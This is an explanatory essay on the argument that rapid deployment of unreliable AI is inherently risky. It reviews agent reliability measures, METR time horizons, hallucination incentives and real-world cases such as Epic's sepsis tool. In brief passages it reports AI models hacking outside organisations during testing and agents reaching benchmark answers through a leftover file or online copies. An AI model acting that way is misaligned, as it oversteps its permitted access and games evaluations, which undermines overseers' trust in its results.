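# The "runaway train" argument about AI: whether fast deployment of unreliable, poorly understood systems is inherently risky

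## The argument and its premises

The runaway-train argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are crude, that they are improving and spreading faster than anyone can understand or regulate them, and that people should therefore expect a serious failure unless someone slows the process down. Researchers, journalists and politicians have all used the image of the train, but some fear a flood of false information, others a large accident, and others the loss of human control over machines cleverer than people. A "crash" here means an accident or a large failure, not a fall in share prices.

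Most of the systems at issue are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text until they can continue a passage plausibly. These programs can then answer questions, summarise documents or write software. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and it learns its behaviour from examples rather than written instructions, so its developers cannot trace a mistake to a line of code. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that someone reads, but an agent may act on its mistake, for example by deleting a file, before anyone can catch it.

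Development means building and training a system, and deployment means using it for real tasks. A government could slow one without slowing the other, so it matters which one an argument is about. But the distinction is not clean, because testing is part of development and can still affect outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

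Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and developers usually report it as a score on a standard test. Reliability covers how consistently and predictably the system performs, how well it withstands small changes, and how bad its failures are. Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 tasks right. One always fails on the same ten, and its users have learned which ten. The other fails on a different ten every day. Their scores are equal, but only the first system's users can plan around its mistakes.

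### Rudin's train

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who runs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, compared AI to a runaway train in two short pieces from February 2023. In Duke Today's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Boom a 'Runaway Train'?* she described AI technology as "like a runaway train and we are trying to chase it on foot". She said this because the technology was improving so quickly, and she found it amazing what it could do compared with even a year or two before.

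Rudin complained that software could now generate misinformation very quickly. She said recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and advertisements a person sees, pushed people in directions they had not chosen and gave them almost no way to adjust the feed. In her view, technology companies imposed all this on the public because it made money, and the monopolies among them faced little pressure to compete on ethics. She added that the federal government still had no commission for AI despite years of warning. When the interviewer asked for her worst case, she named a future war caused partly by misinformation.

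She made much the same case in *How dangerous is AI?*, an op-ed in The Hill, where she called the spread of lies the worst feature of AI. Her examples were the Rohingya massacre in Myanmar, misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, and the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. She asked the government to license the users and developers of facial recognition, make social media companies legally responsible for what they carry, enforce monopoly law, and set up an agency for AI. She wanted decisions that deeply affect people's lives to be made with interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. She wrote that without regulation, the public was very likely in for an avalanche of misinformation.

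If anything, Rudin treated AI as too effective, and neither piece claims that it will crash because it is crude. She complained, for instance, that AI can easily find child abuse images online and that companies do not let it remove them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes intentional harm (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) from unintentional harm (failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from the way an organisation fits a system into its work). Most of Rudin's examples are of intentional harm (in her words, humans had turned algorithms into weapons), but the full runaway-train argument depends mainly on unintentional harm.

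She also did not ask for a halt in either piece. Some weeks later, more than 1,000 scientists, researchers and executives, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. WRAL TechWire, a news site in her part of North Carolina, mentioned the letter alongside her remark about the train.

### Later versions

At a panel of American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reported. He added that the builders acknowledge that they do not understand how it works or where it is heading, in remarks recorded in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*. Rudin's train was outrunning the regulators, but in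 Sanders's version the people driving it cannot explain it or stop it either, and his demands are correspondingly larger. In September he announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, and renewed his call for a pause on advanced development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Some advocates of stopping AI altogether compare its development to a train heading towards a cliff in fog. They concede that there may be no cliff, but argue that nobody can see where it would be. A plan to brake when the edge comes into view therefore works only if the train is going slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. Halting AI development would also take time, since governments would have to negotiate a halt with one another before any company had to obey it.

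Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) uses a third vehicle, a car. It starts with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, which at the turn of the year produced millions of sexualised edits of photographs of people, including minors. The article blames a gap between what laboratories want their models to do and what the models do. It also cites OpenAI researchers who admitted in 2024 that engineers cannot reason about the safety of neural networks as they do about the safety of cars. It ends by picturing humanity in a car that the laboratories do not know how to drive.

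That article also compares the risk from AI with the risk from nuclear reactors. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave on average a nine percent chance that machines matching or exceeding human performance would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity, whereas the reported risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor is below 0.005 percent per year. The two figures measure different things, since the first is an average of opinions about a single historical outcome and the second is an engineering estimate for each year of operation. Over a century the reactor figure adds up to about half a percent, and a damaged core is a far smaller event than a disaster for the species. The survey shows that worry is common in the field, but not that the risk is so many times larger than a reactor's.

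### The argument step by step

Put together from its various users, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems are unreliable. They make mistakes that their users cannot predict.
2. Errors can grow. One mistake can pass into the next step of a task, or into other systems, and end in a much larger failure.
3. Use spreads faster than correction. People put the systems to work in new places before anyone has found and repaired the existing faults.
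4. Understanding lags. Developers cannot fully explain why a system behaves as it does, so they cannot say in advance where it will fail.
5. Nobody can readily stop the process. Companies and states compete, and no regulator has a brake within reach.
6. So caution is due, in the form of slower deployment or stronger checks before it.

Several of these premises also appear in work that doesn't use the train metaphor. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls the benefits of AI overstated and underproven, a claim related to premise 1. Research on industrial disasters supports premise 2. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of classifier accuracy, draws on Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima to argue that focusing on reliable components misses risks that arise in the whole system of machines, people and institutions. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar,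 writes of "algorithmic black swans", large and hard-to-predict harms from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. He reasons that these harms are hard to foresee because AI progress is also hard to foresee, since a larger model trained on more data can acquire different kinds of abilities, sometimes without warning. His reasoning supports premise 4 and makes premise 3 urgent.

The word "crude" in premise 1 is ambiguous. It may describe the systems, which get things wrong, or the methods for controlling them. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal who wants AI development stopped, uses the second sense. He told Democracy Now! that break-ins by AI models during tests are to be expected because control techniques are so primitive. In the same interview, he said people had predicted for years that AI would hit a wall, and that each new generation of systems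 had proved them wrong. Someone can believe both that AI is impressively capable and that the methods for controlling it are crude, and rising test scores are not evidence against that view.

The argument needs premise 1 because without it there are no errors to grow. If premise 2 is false, the errors stay small and total harm rises only in proportion to the number of tasks, as it does with typing mistakes. Premise 3 introduces speed. Suppose a fault spoils one task in 10,000 and engineers need 30 days to find and repair it. At 1,000 tasks a day, the fault spoils three tasks before it is repaired. At a million tasks a day, it spoils 3,000, even though the system is no less reliable. Premise 4 makes the repair take longer than 30 days. Premise 5 rules out the obvious remedy of carrying on until trouble appears and then stopping.

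The move from premise 5 to the conclusion also depends on an assumption that people who make the argument seldom state, which is that somebody will use the time gained by slowing down. If nobody tests, repairs or studies the systems during a year's delay, the public will face the same faults a year later.

### Two readings of "inherently risky"

People who call fast deployment inherently risky may mean that harm is certain. For small and middling failures this is true but tells us little, because the same is true of lifts, aircraft and surgery. If a system has an independent chance *p* of failing badly on each task, the chance of at least one bad failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at ten million, that chance is above 99.99 percent. The formula doesn't include speed, so a slow rollout takes longer to reach ten million tasks but is just as likely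 to have had a bad failure by then, unless somebody has reduced *p* in the meantime.

No one can be certain about the largest harms. According to The Korea Times, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous. That assessment predates the July disclosures about models hacking outside organisations, and some experts would now describe the risk more strongly. Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen.

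On the other, comparative reading, fast deployment is inherently risky if its expected harm is higher than that of slower deployment, other things equal. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. The system at release, the tasks people give it, and the money and staff that go into safety are the same in both cases. The difference is how many people come to depend on the system before the staff have had time to find its faults.

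This comparative claim is the one worth testing, because evidence can count for or against it. Neither a year without accidents nor a single major accident would settle it, since the same accident might have happened if deployment had been half as fast. Even if the claim is true, slowing deployment may not be worthwhile, since people who would have benefited from a system have to wait for it.

On this reading, the risk depends on both the system and its use. Rudin's remarks in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) fit that view. She said she dislikes deploying anything she does not understand if she can avoid it, but she accepts opaque models where errors matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as with organ outlines in medical scans. Rapid deployment might then be harmless in some fields and reckless in others.

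### Three replies

One reply is that unreliability itself slows adoption, because firms that pay for a system's mistakes will keep it out of work where mistakes are expensive. Michael Klein, introducing an EconoFact interview (2026), remarked that companies look for ways to insulate themselves from the downside of AI. But a firm with such protection may feel free to adopt AI faster.

Another reply is that people learn how to make a system safer by using it and finding its faults, so withholding it also delays that learning.

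The remaining reply is that the danger comes from capability rather than crudeness, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that blunders. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Chicago Policy Review, takes this view of superintelligent AI. This reply still supports caution, but for a different reason.

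## How reliability is measured, and what the tests show

Testers usually give an AI agent a fixed set of tasks with known answers, run it once on each, and report its accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. By this measure, agents improved quickly in 2025. The best accuracy on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12 percent to 66.3 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Agents still failed about one in three attempts on tests of this kind.

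An AI system that fails one in three OSWorld tasks scores only about six percentage points below people. A failure rate alone is not enough to support the runaway-train argument, because the argument's first premise is that users cannot predict the mistakes. Running each task once provides no evidence for or against this premise.

### What repeated runs add

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing a task each time it tries, independently of its other attempts. In five runs, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1^5, or 0.99999, and the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k runs as pass@k, and the chance of success in all k runs as pass^k. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version works cares about pass@5, but a customer-service department cares about pass^5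 because each customer gets only one run.

Both figures rise when the agent becomes more accurate, so neither isolates how much it varies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that does. They work at Princeton University, and they call the measure outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs in which the agent completed a given task, and the sum runs over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, because the formula measures repeatability, not success. A task it completes half the time contributes 0, and one it completes 90 percent of the time contributes (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

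Two agents with 50 percent accuracy can therefore get opposite scores. An agent that completes the same half of the tasks on every run scores 1. One that has an even chance of completing each task scores 0, given enough runs. Five runs are too few for this and overstate the score of an inconsistent agent. The second agent would average 0.2 because some of its runs would agree by chance.

An earlier draft of the study, from February 2026, contained a mistake in this formula. It gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all succeed or all fail, so four successes in five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Consistency figures quoted from the draft are therefore too low. Four readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public page where the team posts its results, explains the correction.

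### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues took from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. It covers an agent's outcomes, the path it takes and the resources it uses. An agent that makes three tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request may get the right answer both times, but nobody can budget for it or easily audit it.

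Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change slightly. The researchers test it in three ways: they make tools fail, alter the format of the data, and rephrase the instructions without changing the meaning. For each disturbance, they divide the new accuracy by the old one and cap the result at 1. If an agent's accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent when users rephrase their requests, its robustness to prompts is 0.75.

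Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence helps a user decide when to trust it, and it has two parts. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is how reliably the agent reports higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on everything and succeeds 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

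The study combines the two using the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference, across tasks, between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent maximises its expected score by reporting its true probability of success.

Safety in this study covers only how often an agent breaks a rule during legitimate work, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the worst violation is. To calculate the safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, on a scale up to 1, and subtract the product from 1. They do not test whether an agent resists attackers or has acceptable goals.

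The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers leave safety out because averages hide rare, severe violations. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99 tasks and does the worst possible damage on the hundredth would have a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including that score in the average would make the agent look more reliable, even though the hundredth task might be reason enough never to deploy it. The researchers suggest treating safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet.

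### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90 percent of such questions right. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, with the agent talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

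Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the team turned down the setting that randomizes a model's word choice, so most of the remaining variation came from hardware rounding and server load. Another model wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and sentence fragments. The researchers also gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing and changed the names and formats of data fields. At the end of each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the records for broken rules.

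They found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. On Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The range is narrow partly because of how the score is calculated. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69, because it fails consistently and because disturbances hardly lower an accuracy that is already close to the minimum. Most agents also cope almost perfectly with broken tools and altered formats, so a third of the average has little room to rise. The result supports the claim that accuracy and reliability don't always rise together, but the two slopes are not on the same scale and can't be compared directly.

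Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the tracker, which the researchers call low. If an agent always gets the same result on some tasks and has a 50% chance of success on each run of the others, a score of 0.85 with five runs per task means that roughly one task in five is of the second kind. That would be tolerable in a drafting tool but hard to accept in a system that issues refunds. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task. Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

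Rephrased requests caused more trouble than breakdowns. Most of the leading models handled paraphrases on τ-bench with little loss, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request has only a few valid actions however it is worded, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the misunderstanding then grows.

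Recent models, and the Claude models in particular, gave confidence estimates much closer to their real success rates than earlier models did. They also broke fewer rules. The share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67 percent for the least accurate agent to 99 percent for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. The remaining violations are not necessarily milder. The study describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but for ten of the 15 agents on the tracker, the average violation is weighted at least as heavily as one graded "medium".

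Discrimination is the main weakness. It improved on τ-bench, from a low base, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. The tracker measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent, at 80.0 percent, scores 0.54. An agent with that accuracy could get a Brier score of about 0.84 by reporting 80 percent confidence on every task, which would not help users tell its successes from its failures. This agent scored lower, at 0.81.

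A common plan is to let an agent handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person, which works only if the agent can identify the hard ones. On τ-bench, handing over the cases with the lowest stated confidence would have helped most models no more than handing over cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### How far the results reach

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what people do with agents. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The team also used only one scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it) for each benchmark, and a better scaffold might produce a steadier agent. They used a language model to judge safety, and that model has reliability problems of its own. Because the team suppressed randomness where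 it could, agents in ordinary use may vary more than these did.

Faulty tests can also make agents look better or worse than they are. When the team dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose and calibration improved, since an agent looks overconfident if it solves a task but is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Such faults are common. Stanford HAI reports a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found 2 to 42 percent of questions invalid, depending on the benchmark. The Princeton team found the opposite problem on GAIA, where agents could get the answers from a file left in their working directory or from websites that host copies of the test. The team closed these routes for the final version.

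Each model added to the tracker since January 2026 had followed the same pattern, with a clear jump in accuracy and a smaller gain in reliability. The newest models on the tracker date from April and May 2026. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and a newer generation might break the pattern.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree in principle but think the engineering definition does not yet apply to AI agents. People disagree about whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance all the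 requests and web pages an agent will meet. The scores from Rabanser and colleagues are useful for comparing agents under test conditions, but a hospital or an airline cannot use them to work out its own failure rate.

### Why models guess

An agent that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones will sometimes state a falsehood with full confidence. People call this a hallucination when a language model does it. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in September 2025 that both the training and grading of language models reward guessing.

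Part of the explanation is that, in training, a language model learns to continue a text plausibly. Writers who mention a person's date of birth nearly always give a date rather than admit they don't know it. If the person is famous, the right date appears many times in the training data, but even if the person is obscure, the most plausible continuation is a date, so the model produces one that is probably wrong.

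Most tests then reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will on average score 73 points and make 27 false statements. If it admits ignorance, it will score 70 points and make none. A developer who picks models by their scores will choose the one that guesses, even though most users would probably prefer the one that admits ignorance.

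Testers could discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 percent for a one-point penalty and 75 percent for a three-point penalty. A test could state the penalty in advance so that a model can answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain otherwise.

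The Brier score works on the same principle. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right loses 0.9 points on average if it reports 100 percent confidence, but only 0.09 if it reports 10 percent. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person. GAIA, like most benchmarks, gives credit only for an answer that matches the key, so an agent that stops and asks for help gets the same zero as one that invents a wrong answer.

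The confidence data from the Princeton tests fit this account but do not prove it. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat. On GAIA, the agents were better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Overconfidence is therefore not a fixed property of language models. The researchers suspect that developers have been training against it, but the companies do not publish enough about their methods for outsiders to check.

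### Whether high accuracy would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect the gap to last because researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. This is their reply to the possible objection that measures of reliability will matter less as accuracy rises. They accept the objection for perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time.

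In *New Paper*, a post introducing the February draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan considered a stronger version of the objection, in which an agent is right 99 percent of the time and its users tolerate the occasional unpredictable failure. They answered that high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before the nature of the failures stops mattering. For a company handling 10,000 requests a day, 99 percent accuracy means 100 failures daily, and 99.999 percent means one every ten days. They did not think agents built on language models were on track to reach that level, though they said time would tell.

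They also conceded that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. They doubt future progress because they assume each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. That seems a reasonable guess, but two years of data from agents that rarely exceed 80 percent cannot confirm it.

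How accurate a system needs to be also depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant catches many of its mistakes before they do damage, which helps to explain why such assistants have spread despite their errors. Nobody reviews the actions of an unattended agent before it takes them, so a 90 percent success rate could be useful in a coding assistant but unacceptable in the agent.

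### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a different way to measure the gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs AI agents six times on each task. It fits a curve that relates the length of a task, in human working time, to an agent's chance of completing it. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 80 percent.

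The gap between the two horizons is wide:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (larger task suite) | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

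The first row comes from METR's original task suite, and the others from the larger suite that METR adopted in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the larger suite, and the new values generally fell within the earlier margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5 to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, its tasks have to be about an eighth as long by the newer figures, or a tenth as long by the older ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same 50 percent horizon, but their 80 percent horizons differ by more than half an hour. That could be a real difference in reliability between two equally capable models, or it could be noise, since the uncertainty in such estimates has been around a factor of two in each direction.

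A model with a 50 percent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, that is an outcome consistency of at least about 0.67. Much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks, which users could avoid if they recognised them in advance. Few can, because an AI system's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

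METR's researchers also read the trend more favourably than the Princeton team does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The two findings are compatible because METR counts it as reliability when an agent completes longer tasks by noticing and fixing its own mistakes, whereas the Princeton measures try to remove the effect of accuracy and describe the pattern of the remaining failures. At any fixed task length, then, agents fail less often than they used to, but their failures are only slightly easier to predict.

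Because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. It does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 50 and 80 percent figures allow a rough estimate of the task lengths an agent can handle at higher success rates. Going from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, each further fourfold rise in the odds shortens the task by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite that factor was 10.7, so odds of 16:1 (94 percent) correspond to tasks of about two and a half minutes, and odds of 64:1 (98.5 percent) to about 14 seconds. The second estimate is too far outside the range METR can measure well to be useful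 for planning. Agents complete many longer tasks without trouble, and a single curve does not separate the tasks they have mastered from those they have not.

Direct evidence of very low failure rates also requires many test runs. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and for once in 100,000, about 300,000. The Princeton team ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they rely on both testing and detailed analysis of how each component can fail. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an AI system applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a company that changes its model, instructions or tools has to test the affected parts again.

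## The record of AI systems in use

AI systems in daily use perform far more tasks than testers could set them, so records of that use should show how often they fail. Judging a record requires knowing how often people used the system, how many uses went wrong, how serious the failures were, and how well people would have managed without the system. Few published records include all four.

### Why incident lists give no failure rate

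Researchers and journalists keep public lists of AI incidents, and the lists get longer every year. The lists include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and calculating a failure rate also requires the number of uses. If people use a system four times as much, or reporters become four times as likely to write about its mistakes, the list grows fourfold even though the system is just as reliable. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify the causes of failure and do not calculate rates from them.

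An older set of data includes the missing denominator, in this case miles driven, and shows how much it matters. From December 2017 to November 2019, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads reported their mileage and every disengagement, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
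| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | no clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | no clear change |

Waymo had the worst record of the four companies by raw count but the best per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox drove fewer than 100,000. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall slightly over the two years, but it varied so much from month to month that Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from chance.

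Even with the mileage, these figures are a poor measure of safety because they count disengagements, not crashes. A nervous test driver who takes over at every doubt produces more disengagements than a complacent one, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts does not count.

The same problem affects a figure in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay from about 2023 by a former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety agency. She linked AI in American vehicles to at least 25 deaths, but she counted driverless cars together with the far more numerous cars that only assist a driver, and gave no mileage for either. The deaths are reason enough to investigate, but we can't tell from the total whether the systems are more or less dangerous than the drivers they assist or replace.

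### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when that risk is high. The first version of the tool, which is not a language model, added up weighted measurements from the patient's record, a simple and long-established method.

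Epic reported that the tool scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. This is a measure of discrimination, as in the Princeton tests, and guessing would score 50 percent. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh and his colleagues got 63 percent when they checked the tool on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan.

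The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, so staff received alerts on about 38 stays for each patient the tool might have helped.

Singh gave two reasons for the gap between his results and Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, so it had built a tool to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients.

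Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the tool depended on clinicians' suspicions of sepsis. They scored the tool three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | Discrimination | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
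| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The tool could therefore score well by following the doctors, but it did no better than chance at the only time a warning would have told them something new. Part of the drop may come from the sparser records available early in a stay. The tool also did better at some other hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports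 scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability tests, cite the case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They blame complex models with unrestricted inputs, which make such errors hard to catch. The input was at fault, but the model was about as simple as such models get, and its more complex replacement works better.

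Epic released that replacement in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the new version to their own past patients. The new version's discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, so little of its performance depended on those signs.

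The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The researchers also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the tool's scores are unstable in the first hour when no blood count is available.

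By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, although nobody had yet published an outside test of it across several health systems. Epic had corrected the fault, but the corrected version spread before the independent evidence was available, as the faulty one had. This is good evidence for the argument's third premise, that use spreads faster than correction.

### Chatbots that advise patients

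Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what is wrong with them and where to seek care. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

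The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most people in both chose wrongly.

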